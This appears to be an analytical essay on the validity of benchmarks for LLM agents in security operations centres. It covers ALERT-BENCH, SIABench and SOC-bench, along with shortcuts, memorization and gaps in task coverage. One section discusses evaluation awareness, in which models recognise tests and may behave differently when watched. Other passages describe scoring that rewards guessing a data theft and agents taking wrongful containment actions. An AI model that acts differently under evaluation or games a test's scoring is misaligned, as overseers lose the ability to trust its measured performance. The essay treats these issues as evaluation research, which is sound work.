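GPT-4.1's F1 ranged from 0.371 to 0.958 across six designs. Chain-of-verification, in which the model reaches a decision, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises, scored lowest. A single pass with at most three tool calls scored 0.744. AIDA, which Tsegai and colleagues developed after studying the failures of the other five designs, scored highest. It wrongly dismissed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the single pass and 70.2% for chain-of-verification.

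AIDA divides the work among several agents. The Strategist decides what evidence to gather, and an ordinary program runs the searches. The Strategist must then give a verdict and cite evidence for it. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then either decides the case or orders another round of investigation, up to three rounds in total. The Judge's instructions require stronger evidence for dismissing an alert than for escalating it.

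Extra computing doesn't explain the difference, because AIDA used about 33,900 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per alert and chain-of-verification used about 33,400. The verification step made chain-of-verification's results worse. Its F1 was 0.669 before that step. The model then changed 157 of its decisions, and 132 of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

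AIDA's advantage may come more from its instructions than from its division of labour. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone scored 0.917 and the full design scored 0.952, a difference that could be chance. The Strategist's prompt tells the model to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision, and that the text of an alert may be the only sign that an attacker is scanning a system. This advice is very useful on this benchmark because 220 of the 225 attack alerts come from two kinds of scanning. A human analyst would also benefit from the same briefing and would still remember it in their next job, whereas the agent has it only while it remains in the prompt.

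The choice of model still matters. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on the same 300 alerts with five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model with nine billion parameters, scored 0.952, the same as GPT-4.1. The other four scored between 0.098 and 0.777, and two of them were much larger than Qwen. A buyer could not have predicted these results from the harness alone or from the model's size.

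Tsegai and colleagues compared all six designs only with GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. A stronger model might depend less on its harness, but their results don't show whether it would.

The gaps between designs may arise because the model has the ability all along and a poor harness hides it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. A score of 0.371 did not prove that GPT-4.1 lacked the competence to triage alerts. But the autonomy claim is about performance. A SOC that installs the chain-of-verification agent will miss the attacks that agent misses, even if the same model would do better in a different harness.

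The combination can also change after the test. Tsegai and colleagues identify the exact release of GPT-4.1 they used, but a commercial security product may keep its name while the vendor replaces the model or rewrites the prompt. The published score would then describe a system no longer in use.

### Test-takers form a large population of separate individuals

To find out what a test measures, psychologists give it to a large sample of people and study the pattern of their answers. Sühr and colleagues set out the usual model:

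Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is a person's score on question i, ξ is their underlying ability, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the question reflects that ability, αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is noise. Test developers estimate the loadings from which scores rise and fall together across people. Before comparing two groups, they also check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Without it, a gap between the groups may come from the test rather than from a difference in ability.

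This condition can easily fail for models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions can raise its average score considerably, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had increased. Training on database queries could raise a model's score on ExCyTIn-Bench in the same way.

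Checking for this takes a large sample of test-takers, and it isn't clear what a large sample of LLMs would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on very few pre-trained ones. Researchers haven't settled whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population, since a change of prompt can make it answer like a different person. Blue-team studies have far fewer models. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested 23 on SecRespond. If a study had 24 models in six families of four, and scores within a family correlated at 0.8, its estimate of an average would be about as precise as one from 24 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 7 independent models.

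Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that human populations have no equivalent of scaling laws, the regular improvement of LLMs as they get larger and train on more data. When researchers apply statistical models of human ability to LLM benchmarks, the main "ability" they extract is largely a proxy for model size. This complicates the nomological network that Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up. If agents that triage well also choose good containment measures, the two skills may be directly related, or larger models may simply be better at both.

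To address this, Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an LLM's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores, with an allowance for measurement error. It fitted leaderboard data better than the standard psychological model and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws. The analysis is therefore possible, but it needs results from many LLMs of known size, and the leading commercial developers rarely publish the sizes of theirs.

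A second human reviewer is useful because two analysts have different blind spots. ALERT-BENCH gives some reason to doubt that a second agent would be as useful. On the 300-alert subset, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B each missed four attacks and raised one false alarm when run in AIDA. They disagreed on only two alerts, so they shared four of their five errors, even though different companies had developed them. Some of these shared errors may come from the data, because a few attack alerts in the benchmark rest on log lines identical to harmless ones.

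Changing the harness produced more variety. With GPT-4.1, each of the five simpler designs missed at least 91 of the 225 attack alerts, but only 26 alerts were missed by all five. Weak designs have more room to disagree than strong ones, though. A SOC that wants one agent to check another would get almost no independence from copies of the same agent, and it can't assume that a different model will be as independent as a human colleague.

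### Passing implies ordinary abilities that the test leaves out

An exam for security analysts is unlikely to test whether a candidate would notice that a log source had gone silent, or would call a colleague before disconnecting the payroll server. Examiners can leave these out because people who can reconstruct an intrusion would nearly always do both. Freiesleben observes that people who hear that someone is a good reasoner also expect related strengths, such as a good memory, and tend to make the same inference about an LLM. Long experience supports this inference about people, but an LLM may have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses.

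Some of the best evidence of this unevenness comes from simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right would all be right about 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, so occasional scattered errors are enough to produce most of this drop.

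These figures show that a model can do advanced mathematics and still be unreliable on questions that no examiner would think of asking a mathematician. They don't show how often an agent would make elementary mistakes in a SOC, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for an agent that reads logs.

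A set of engineering problems comes closer to the work of a SOC. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52 standard problems, and four solved them all, but the models differed in how well they rejected problems with false premises. Analysts often meet false premises. A manager may ask which account the attacker used when there was no attacker, or a search may come back empty because the server stopped sending its logs. High scores on well-posed questions don't show whether an agent will object to a flawed one.

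The unevenness can also favour the agent. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relative position but only 71.3% of questions about whether objects were within a certain distance. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, so its lead was larger on the questions that people found harder. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. A SOC agent might likewise excel at tedious work, such as reading every line of a long log.

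If a benchmark doesn't test an ability, that doesn't show that the agent lacks it. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against anthropocentric bias, which includes overlooking a capacity because a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. For example, an agent that checks the volume of every log source each minute doesn't need an experienced analyst's feeling that things are too quiet. It is better to test directly whether the agent notices missing logs, for instance by cutting off a log source halfway through a scenario. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) treats competence at a defined task and general suitability for a job as different targets, although employers can often treat them as one when assessing human applicants.

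### Test-takers do their best and behave the same way at work

Exam candidates usually want to pass, so a low mark suggests that they couldn't do the work. Employers also assume that good candidates will work roughly as they did in the exam. This assumption is less safe because people behave better when watched, which is one reason employers use probation periods.

An LLM may fail a task it has the skill to do. Investigating an intrusion can involve reading malicious code and explaining how it works, and a model trained not to help attackers may refuse. If a benchmark counts the refusal as a wrong answer, its score reflects the developer's safety policy as well as the model's skill.

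A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones clearly better than chance, but not as well as people. The models did this more easily with transcripts of agents at work than with transcripts of chats. Blue-team scenarios may offer plenty of clues, such as a fictional company or a question with one neat answer.

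An agent can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes a rubric for judging studies of this kind. For the best rating on construct validity, a study has to distinguish situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, from general instruction-following. If an agent investigates more thoroughly in a benchmark than in a working SOC, it may have recognised the test, or it may simply have been following an instruction in the benchmark's prompt to be thorough. To tell which, researchers could remove the clues that a scenario is a test, keep the instructions the same and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

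### Treating the deployed system as the test-taker

These failures don't refute Messick's framework, which concerns how scores are interpreted and doesn't require a human test-taker. Its defenders can redefine the test-taker as one fixed system, made up of a particular model release and its prompts, tools and permissions, and then ask what conclusions that system's score supports.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, give a way of doing this for AI. They first ask whether the claim someone wants to make is about a criterion, which people can measure directly, or a construct, which they can't. They then look at how far the claim goes beyond the measurement, because a claim that goes further needs more evidence. For example, if a system can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it takes little further evidence to conclude that it can answer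 linear algebra questions from a textbook. It takes much more to conclude that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also draws on things like common sense and adaptability.

Three claims about the fixed system of GPT-4.1 and AIDA need progressively more evidence. The first is that it would miss few attacks among further alerts of the same kind. ALERT-BENCH measures this criterion directly, so Salaudeen and colleagues would mainly ask whether the alerts cover the relevant cases and whether the result holds in the setting where someone wants to rely on it. The second is that the system would miss few attacks in a live SOC. This is a different criterion, so the claim also needs evidence that the benchmark predicts results there. The third is that the system can run a SOC. This claim is about a construct and needs every kind of evidence Salaudeen and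 colleagues list, including evidence about the consequences of acting on the claim. Tsegai and colleagues don't make this third claim. They present AIDA as a way to support human analysts, not to make decisions autonomously, and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues don't treat every kind of validity as part of construct validity, so they can accept a narrow, useful prediction without a theory of the ability behind it. This suits a buyer who wants to know how many alerts of a certain type an agent will get wrong. But it doesn't help defend the claim that an agent can run a SOC on its own, since that job involves far more than any single prediction covers.

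Redefining the test-taker largely restores the assumption of stability, provided that the SOC retests after every change of model, prompt or tool. That could be expensive. AIDA's results suggest that a few sentences in a prompt may matter a great deal, so the SOC can't safely skip retesting after small changes. It also can't keep the same system forever, because attackers change their methods and vendors withdraw old models.

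The shortage of independent models matters less when a SOC evaluates one fixed system, because estimating how often that system misses attacks requires a large sample of incidents rather than models. The shortage still matters to anyone who claims that a benchmark measures a general skill that agents possess to different degrees. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be good at ranking models, citing image-recognition work in which models kept their order on newly built versions of a test although their accuracy changed. A reliable ranking would help a SOC choose between two agents, but the decision to stop reviewing an agent's verdicts depends on how many attacks it misses. Keeping the system unchanged also doesn't stop copies of it from making the same mistakes.

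Freezing an agent's configuration doesn't reduce the uncertainty about its untested abilities. An agent that doesn't notice when a log source stops sending data will still not notice after its configuration is frozen.

Refusals become easier to interpret, because they now count as part of the system's performance. An agent that refuses to examine a malicious script has failed to investigate, whatever its underlying skill. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because a benchmark and a working SOC can give the same system different clues about whether it is being tested. Finding out whether it behaves differently requires comparing its behaviour in the benchmark with its behaviour on real alerts, where nothing indicates that it is being scored.

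## Do the tasks cover the work of a SOC?

Researchers need to compare a benchmark with a description of the whole job to find what the benchmark leaves untested. This comparison belongs to the content aspect of construct validity in Messick's framework.

Test developers usually get their description of a job from a job analysis. They watch and interview people who do the job, list the tasks, and ask experienced workers how often each one comes up and how much damage a mistake would do. They use the answers to write a blueprint, which sets how much of the test each part of the job should take up. Experts then check whether any questions are irrelevant and whether anything important is missing. Official guidance, lists of job tasks and a few field studies together give a reasonable picture of SOC work, though none of them is a full job analysis.

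### What the work consists of

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It divides incident response into detecting, responding and recovering. Much of the advice is about setting priorities and working with people outside the response team. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues consider judging an incident's overall risk and setting its priority perhaps the most critical decisions in the process, and they advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. An organisation's leaders may keep the power to shut down a critical service. Lawyers advise on whom the law requires the team to notify, and the owners of the affected systems help decide what to restore first. Before restoring anything, the team has to check the backups for signs of the attacker.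 Response and recovery usually took a day or two when NIST published its previous guidance in 2012, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

The NICE framework, a US government catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, describes similar work from the employee's side. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, lists 29 tasks for the incident response role, following version 2.0.0 of the framework. Nine of them involve coordinating, documenting, reporting or advising, including advising the police as a technical expert. The list does not show how often each task comes up or how much it matters. The US Department of Defense's *531 Cyber Defense Incident Responder* separates core tasks from additional ones, and coordinating the response is a core task.

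These lists don't show how analysts spend their time. To find out, Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent fourteen months in a university's SOC for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026). Two doctoral students trained and worked shifts there as tier-1 analysts. Most of the work was alert triage. For a typical alert, an analyst checked an outside address against threat-intelligence services, searched the SIEM for the internal address that had contacted it, then looked up which device had been using that address and whose it was. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another. Deciding whether the alert was a real intrusion took only a small fraction of the time, but it required knowledge of the organisation's systems, users and recurring alerts. *REFINE* (2026), by researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, similarly argues that good triage in companies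 depends on which systems matter most to the business and how much risk its analysts accept, and that both change too quickly for fixed rules.

This evidence is limited. Banstola and colleagues studied a single SOC where most of the analysts were students. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners, and the earlier studies it lists had between 6 and 21 participants, where they stated a sample size. The evidence can't justify a specific weighting, such as giving triage 60% of the marks in a test, but it is enough to list what a SOC has to do and to notice when a test leaves something out.

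### What the eight benchmarks test

The table shows which of ten SOC functions each of the eight benchmarks covers. "Yes" means the agent has to perform the function and is scored on how well it does so. "Part" means the agent does a fragment of the work, or describes an action without taking it. A few of the cells are debatable.

| Function | CyberSOCEval | SIABench | ExCyTIn-Bench | ALERT-BENCH | SIR-Bench | Cyber Defense Benchmark | SecRespond | SOC-bench |
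|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Part |
| Triage | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Part |
| Investigation | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Threat hunting | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Part | – |
| Detection engineering | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Containment | – | – | – | – | – | – | Part | Part |
| Recovery | – | – | – | – | – | – | Part | – |
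| Communication | – | – | – | – | Part | – | Part | Part |
| Shift handover | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Work with legal and business owners | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Part |

Every "yes" falls under triage, investigation or threat hunting, which all consist of reading evidence and drawing conclusions. None of the eight benchmarks lets an agent change the systems it is defending.

The rows for detection engineering and shift handover are empty. Detection engineering means writing and tuning the rules that raise alerts, and Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests part of it separately. Shift handover means passing unfinished cases to the next team. An agent doesn't work shifts, but it still has to keep track of a case for weeks and explain it to a supervisor who steps in halfway through. SecRespond's progress file comes closest to this, but nobody uses it to take over the case.

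More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't fill these gaps. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on BOTS v1, a public set of 31 scored questions from the software company Splunk. The questions cover investigations of a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. Even if it had worked out every answer from the evidence, this result would not show whether the model can contain an attack or restore a server.

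The missing functions may also be harder for agents than the tested ones. On SecRespond, all 23 models did better at finding problems than at planning how to fix them, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that agents tend to make the obvious first repair and leave the rest undone. A benchmark that tested only detection would have made the same models look better.

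SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review of four benchmarks by a security vendor's research team, argues that the benchmarks, which include CyberSOCEval and ExCyTIn-Bench, test isolated tasks, whereas analysts work through a queue of alerts and move between partly related incidents. In the reviewers' view, the hardest part of the job is deciding which questions to ask, and a benchmark that supplies the question leaves that part untested. The table supports this criticism, though a security vendor has an interest in casting doubt on other companies' tests.

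### SOC-bench and the argument from one campaign

SOC-bench is the most serious attempt to test connected tasks. Cai and colleagues are right that combining single-task benchmarks doesn't reproduce an incident. If an agent overlooks an infected server in a triage benchmark, the mistake doesn't affect its score on a separate containment benchmark. In a real ransomware attack, the server would stay connected, and the encryption might start there.

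Cai and colleagues also make the evidence messy. The alerts are unreliable, the logs are incomplete, and thousands of irrelevant network packets and routine password resets surround the traces of the attack. Complaints from employees who can't open their files arrive later than the technical evidence. In one task, an agent loses points for relying on these complaints, because the attack has already succeeded by then. In the early-detection task, the agent isn't told that the attack is ransomware.

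The scope is narrow, as Cai and colleagues explicitly exclude every other period in the attacked company's SOC and every other kind of attack. They still expect strong results to carry over to real operations. They argue that all five tasks are essential when responding to a large ransomware attack, that together they include a significant part of the coordination among the defenders, and that the dependencies between the tasks are representative.

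The five tasks in SOC-bench may all be essential without being sufficient. Cai and colleagues list risk management and recovery among the representative tasks in incident response, but neither is one of the five. Nelson and colleagues say the most critical decisions fall within risk management.

The claim about dependencies is weaker. Cai and colleagues offer it as an observation and don't compare their incident with others. An attacker could steal a password, read a manager's email and send customers false bank details without encrypting a file or deleting a backup. The forensic task in SOC-bench has no counterpart in that incident, and the investigation would depend on login records and a conversation with the finance department. An agent that had mastered the links between file encryption, data theft and containment might have little idea where to start.

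The conclusion also depends on real operations looking mostly like a major incident. Cai and colleagues say that incident response dominates blue-team work, but Banstola and colleagues found a SOC that spent most of its effort on alerts that turned out to be harmless. Major incidents may be the most important work even if triage takes more hours, and an agent that runs a SOC has to do both.

In Kane's terms, SOC-bench could support a generalisation to similar ransomware attacks, once somebody has tested agents on several of them. Applying its results to blue-team operations as a whole is an extrapolation that no evidence yet supports. A high score would remove only one reason to doubt that an agent can run a SOC, so the benchmark is better suited to showing that an agent isn't ready. An agent that failed badly on fairly scored tasks here shouldn't run a SOC alone, because any SOC may have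 to deal with ransomware.

The design departs furthest from the job in containment. In the Panda task, the agent has to recommend actions, explain the trade-offs and predict what would happen if nobody acted, which is more than most benchmarks require. But nobody carries out the recommendations, and the data follow the historical attack whatever the agent writes. If it rightly recommends isolating a server at one stage, the next stage's logs may still show the attacker using that server. The agent never has to check whether the isolation worked or deal with any disruption it caused. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that several different actions can be valid at the same stage, and they rely on experts to decide which ones earn full marks.

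### Sampling from records of real incidents

Researchers can sample from records of ordinary attacks instead of reproducing one famous attack. Wang and colleagues chose SecRespond's ten scenarios this way, by analysing the alerts, software vulnerabilities and configuration faults on the 372 compromised cloud machines. In four scenarios the attacker exploits a known software flaw, and in another four a weak configuration, such as a login service that accepts unlimited password guesses. Of the remaining two, one begins with a business application and the other with a malicious software package. Because the scenarios stand for a defined set of real cases, readers can ask how well they represent that set.

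The sample reflects the records it was drawn from. Eight of the ten attacks hijack the machine's computing power, often to mine cryptocurrency, which is an easy way to make money from somebody else's server. None encrypts files for ransom. SecRespond and SOC-bench therefore cover quite different parts of the threat, and good results on both would mean more than good results on either alone. The records also contain only machines that somebody knew to be compromised, so intrusions that nobody has noticed can't influence the choice of scenarios.

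Begimher and colleagues sorted the SIR-Bench cases, which they derived from Amazon's records, into four categories: unauthorised access (37.5%), brute-force attacks on passwords (24.4%), misconfiguration (22.0%) and malicious files (16.0%). They report that the share of unauthorised access matches its share of past real incidents, so the mix has some basis in the workload.

The individual cases follow the records less closely. If the original investigation had ended in a false alarm, the team replayed it with real attack actions to make it a true incident. They created false alarms separately, for instance from routine administration that looks like an attack. Reviewers rejected about 15% of the LLM-generated variations, some because the sequence of events was unrealistic and some because it left too little forensic evidence. This is a sensible way to get questions with clear answers, but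 a SOC can't turn down an incident because the attacker left few traces, and skill may matter most in those incidents.

A bigger limitation is that the agent's logs come only from CloudTrail, Amazon's record of requests to its cloud services. CloudTrail can show that someone created a user account, but not which programs ran on a server or which files they changed. In the malicious-file cases, the agent reported only 18.0% of the expected findings that went beyond the alert, compared with 41.9% for unauthorised access. Begimher and colleagues attribute the low figure to the logs, which limit what any agent could discover. That may not be the whole explanation, because their engineers were meant to remove expected findings that the logs couldn't reasonably support. Whatever the cause, SIR-Bench can't show how well an agent would investigate malicious software in a SOC that collects logs from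 inside its servers.

SecRespond has nearly the opposite problem, because the agent can read the whole disk of one compromised machine but can't look at any other. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to search other likely targets as well, since an attacker they miss there can carry on indefinitely.

### What a frozen record leaves out

In all eight benchmarks, the attack is over before the test begins, even in ALERT-BENCH, which has a working SIEM. This means every agent gets the same evidence, other researchers can repeat the test, and mistakes don't harm a real business. Analysts also do much of their forensic work on disk copies and old logs, so a fixed record is a fair way to test that part of the job.

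A recorded attack is much less suitable for testing the response. Nelson and colleagues describe a choice between stopping an attacker at once and watching for a while to learn more, which gives the attacker time in which they may break into other systems. In a recording, waiting carries no such risk. There is also little time pressure. SOC-bench scores its early-detection task by 30-minute stage, so an answer after two minutes earns no more than one after 29.

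A few simulators do let the agent act while an attack is in progress. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes one in which the agent can isolate a machine, block a domain or reset a user's account while the attacker uses stolen passwords to work towards stealing data. Barnes ran four models from before 2026 through 40 incidents each. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 82.5% (GPT-5.2) of incidents. A test that scored only identification would not have recorded these errors. Newer models may show more restraint, and the prompt may have encouraged the models to use the containment tools by listing them all with examples. The damage is also simulated, so an agent that wrongly isolates a machine loses half a point but does not interrupt any customer's service.

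*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) goes further by having an LLM defender with administrator passwords change firewall rules, stop programs and isolate machines while an attacking agent is at work. But the defender starts with full knowledge of the infrastructure, and on one of the platforms it has 30 minutes to prepare before the attack. In a real company, the network diagram may be out of date, and the attacker may already have been inside for weeks.

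Deducting points for a defender's actions also creates problems. CAGE Challenge 4 is a simulated network with a scripted attacker, which researchers use mainly to compare defenders that learn by trial and error. Its scoring deducts points for work that users lose, and one point each time the defenders order a machine restored. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that this restoration penalty made up 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. The simulator also deducts the point when it never carries out the restoration because the agent is still busy with something else. To learn from such a score, a SOC would first have to check whether the penalties resemble its own costs, which differ greatly between a spare laptop and the payroll server.

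Even these simulators always contain an attacker, so they never test an agent on a quiet day. An agent that treats everything as part of an attack will be right more often in the simulator than at work. Testing for this would mean running the agent for several weeks on an ordinary network, with software updates, new employees and people logging in from holiday, and counting how often it disconnects legitimate users.

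## Can an agent score well because of the test's format?

A benchmark can cover the right tasks and still let an agent earn marks without doing the work. In Messick's framework, such marks count as construct-irrelevant variance. An agent might infer the right answer from a surface feature of an alert, remember the incident from its training data, or pick up hints from the question. The form of the answer also matters, because choosing from a list of options is a very different task from searching 100,000 log records without a question as a guide.

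### Reading the label off the alert

Each alert in ALERT-BENCH carries the number of the detection rule that raised it. Tsegai and colleagues list how many attack-related and benign alerts each rule produced:

| Rule | What sets it off | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31101 | A web server answers a request with a 400 error | 187 | 0 |
| 31151 | Repeated 400 errors from the same source | 33 | 0 |
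| 86601 | The start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| 9701 | A successful login to the mail server | 0 | 433 |
| 20101 | A generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| 52507 | An update to the antivirus database | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | Various | 2 | 16 |

Attackers cause many web errors when they scan a site by requesting one address after another to see which exist. Suppose a simple program escalated every alert from rules 31101 and 31151 and dismissed all the others. It would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts and raise no false alarms:

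precision = 220 / 220 = 1.00

recall = 220 / 225 = 0.978

F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.978 / (1.00 + 0.978) = 0.989

Tsegai and colleagues don't report this baseline, but it can be calculated from their counts. It beats AIDA, the best agent design they compared, which scored 0.958. The program would make five mistakes, while AIDA made nineteen, missing seven attacks and raising twelve false alarms.

The comparison is unfair to AIDA in one respect, because whoever writes the program has to know which rules go with attacks. The agents see the rule numbers but not the labels, so they have to work out what each number implies. The five simpler designs received the same alerts and still dismissed at least 40.4% of the attacks, so GPT-4.1 doesn't find the shortcut automatically.

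Tsegai and colleagues may have helped AIDA by testing and adjusting its prompts on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The finished prompts contain no rule numbers, but their advice about scanning suits a sample with so many website scans. Only five of the attack alerts did not come from website scans, and AIDA caught one of them. Two of the five come from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, which is far more serious than a failed page request. Five alerts are too few to measure AIDA's skill at such attacks, but AIDA could not have done much better than the simple program on any of the others.

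A second scenario gives better evidence that AIDA does more than recognise two rules. It contains 337 alerts, about 20 of them from an attack that included scanning, password cracking and data theft. With the same prompts, AIDA missed one attack alert and raised two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.927. It also dismissed all 124 alerts about successful mail logins. But Tsegai and colleagues give no breakdown by rule for this scenario and didn't run the simpler designs on it, so it isn't clear how well a simple program would do. Both scenarios also come from the same family of datasets, so some regularities may carry over.

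The shortcut works because no benign alert in the main sample came from the two web rules. Real websites also produce harmless errors, as when visitors follow dead links or badly written apps request pages that have moved. Adding a few hundred of these errors would make the simple program fail and show whether AIDA can tell a scan from a broken link.

SIABench's triage test has a cruder shortcut. Of its 135 alerts, 35 come from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, and 30 of these are false alarms. A program that called every alert false would be right on 30 of the 35, or 85.7%. Jajodia and colleagues report the same accuracy for DeepSeek-Reasoner, and only 51.4% for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-Reasoner caught four of the five real attacks, so it was clearly more useful than the program would be, but readers could not tell this from its accuracy alone.

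The other 100 alerts are half true and half false, so always giving the same answer earns only 50%. GPT-5 scored 98%. Another shortcut may help, because the dataset behind these alerts keeps attack traffic and harmless traffic in separate recordings. An agent can judge whether the whole recording looks like an attack without linking the alert to any particular traffic. In a company's network, the attacker's connections would be mixed with everyone else's.

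### Remembering the incident

SOC-bench replays the famous Colonial Pipeline attack. News reports in May 2021 said the attackers had taken nearly 100 gigabytes of data, and this detail probably appears many times in the internet text used to train models.

The Mouse task, on data theft, requires five answers worth 20 points each. Its output format instructions include plausible sample answers. The table shows how many points an agent might earn from the news reports and these samples without opening a log, assuming the ground truth matches the reported volume.

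| Answer required | What earns the points | Points without opening a log |
|---|---|---|
| Whether data left the network | The right choice of "Yes" or "No" | 20, from the news or from the sample answer, "Yes" |
| When the theft began | A time within five minutes | Probably 0 |
| How much data left | A figure within 10 gigabytes | 20, from the news or from the sample answer, 95 |
| Which machines took part | A list with at most three machines missing or added | Probably 0 |
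| Which protocols carried the data | All of them for 20, the main one for 10 | 0, 10 or 20, depending on whether the sample answer, HTTPS and DNS, is right |

This adds up to 40 of the 100 points, or 50 to 60 if the sample protocols are partly or wholly right. These totals depend on the ground truth, which Cai and colleagues haven't published. The sample answer of 95 gigabytes would earn its points if the true figure is between 85 and 105. If they scaled the theft down to 30 gigabytes, both the remembered figure and the sample answer would be wrong, and only the 20 points for "Yes" would be certain.

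The scoring also favours "Yes" because an agent that answers "No" has to mark everything else as not applicable and can earn at most 20 points. An agent with weak evidence therefore does better by claiming a theft and guessing the details. A SOC would not want that habit, since a false report of stolen data could set off legal notifications and alarm customers.

Requiring evidence makes memory much less useful. In Tiger, the task of tracing the attack, an agent may well be able to answer from memory that the attackers got in through the company's VPN, its remote-access system. But without supporting evidence from the data, it loses 25 of the 50 points for the entry point. Mouse doesn't require evidence, so requiring a log reference with each answer would be an easy improvement.

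Some knowledge of past attacks is part of the job. An analyst who knows how a ransomware gang usually moves through a network will find its traces faster in the next incident. Knowing that a gang took 100 gigabytes from one company doesn't help in any other incident, so points earned for recalling it don't measure how well an agent would handle the next attack.

Kassianik and colleagues found direct evidence that models can answer blue-team questions from memory. They tested models without any tools on Splunk's BOTS v1 questions, which have been public for years, and found that the models recovered a substantial number of answers, with large differences between models. In the main test, they filtered published solutions out of the web search, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. They therefore warn against taking the absolute scores at face value.

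This makes some of their other results hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points with 309 tool calls over 93 attempts, or about three per attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna earned 83.7% with 1,867 calls, or about 20 per attempt. Kassianik and colleagues argue that success in defence depends on disciplined use of tools, and an expert analyst would indeed need fewer searches than a beginner. But a model that already knows the answer also needs very few, perhaps just one to confirm it, so we can't tell from the number of calls which explanation is right.

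SIABench has the same weakness, because all 25 of its investigations have public write-ups with the answers. Jajodia and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, replaced the names of companies and people, and gave files neutral names, so that "lala.pcap" became "capture.pcap". These changes remove cues that might prompt a model to recall the write-up. But they don't change the evidence inside the files, so the published answers are still correct, and an address or file path could still prompt a model to recall what comes next.

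To check for memorization, Jajodia and colleagues also tested models on investigations published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 41 of 68 questions in seven new network investigations, and GPT-4o correctly answered 25. Averaged by investigation, as in the main benchmark, their scores were 60.7% and 37.5%, compared with 68.6% and 50.6% on SIABench's own network investigations.

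Jajodia and colleagues conclude that memory had little influence, mainly because the better model stayed ahead. That conclusion is too strong, because the order would have been the same if memory had raised both models' scores by about ten points. Both models did worse on the new material, by 8 and 13 points. The drop may be due to memory, or the new investigations may be harder. The mix of difficulty ratings is similar, but seven investigations are too few to tell.

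The evidence on newer models is thinner still. GPT-5 answered 17 of 20 questions in four investigations published after its training data ended. GPT-4o answered 15 of the same 20, twice its success rate on the other seven investigations, so these four were probably much easier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the highest SIABench score, wasn't tested this way because its training data ran to July 2025 and too few later challenges had verified answers. Any benchmark that relies on fresh public material will face the same shortage whenever a new model comes out.

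### Hints in the question

A question reveals what an agent should look for, and sometimes where. Jajodia and colleagues worked with a security expert to remove such hints from the training exercises behind SIABench. They reworded questions that assumed a port scan or a theft of passwords had happened. They also removed the names of technologies, such as PHP or PowerShell, and numbers that show how many items to find. "What are the attacker's two IP addresses?" became a question about whether any addresses that had recently contacted the server looked suspicious. They dropped questions that need outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

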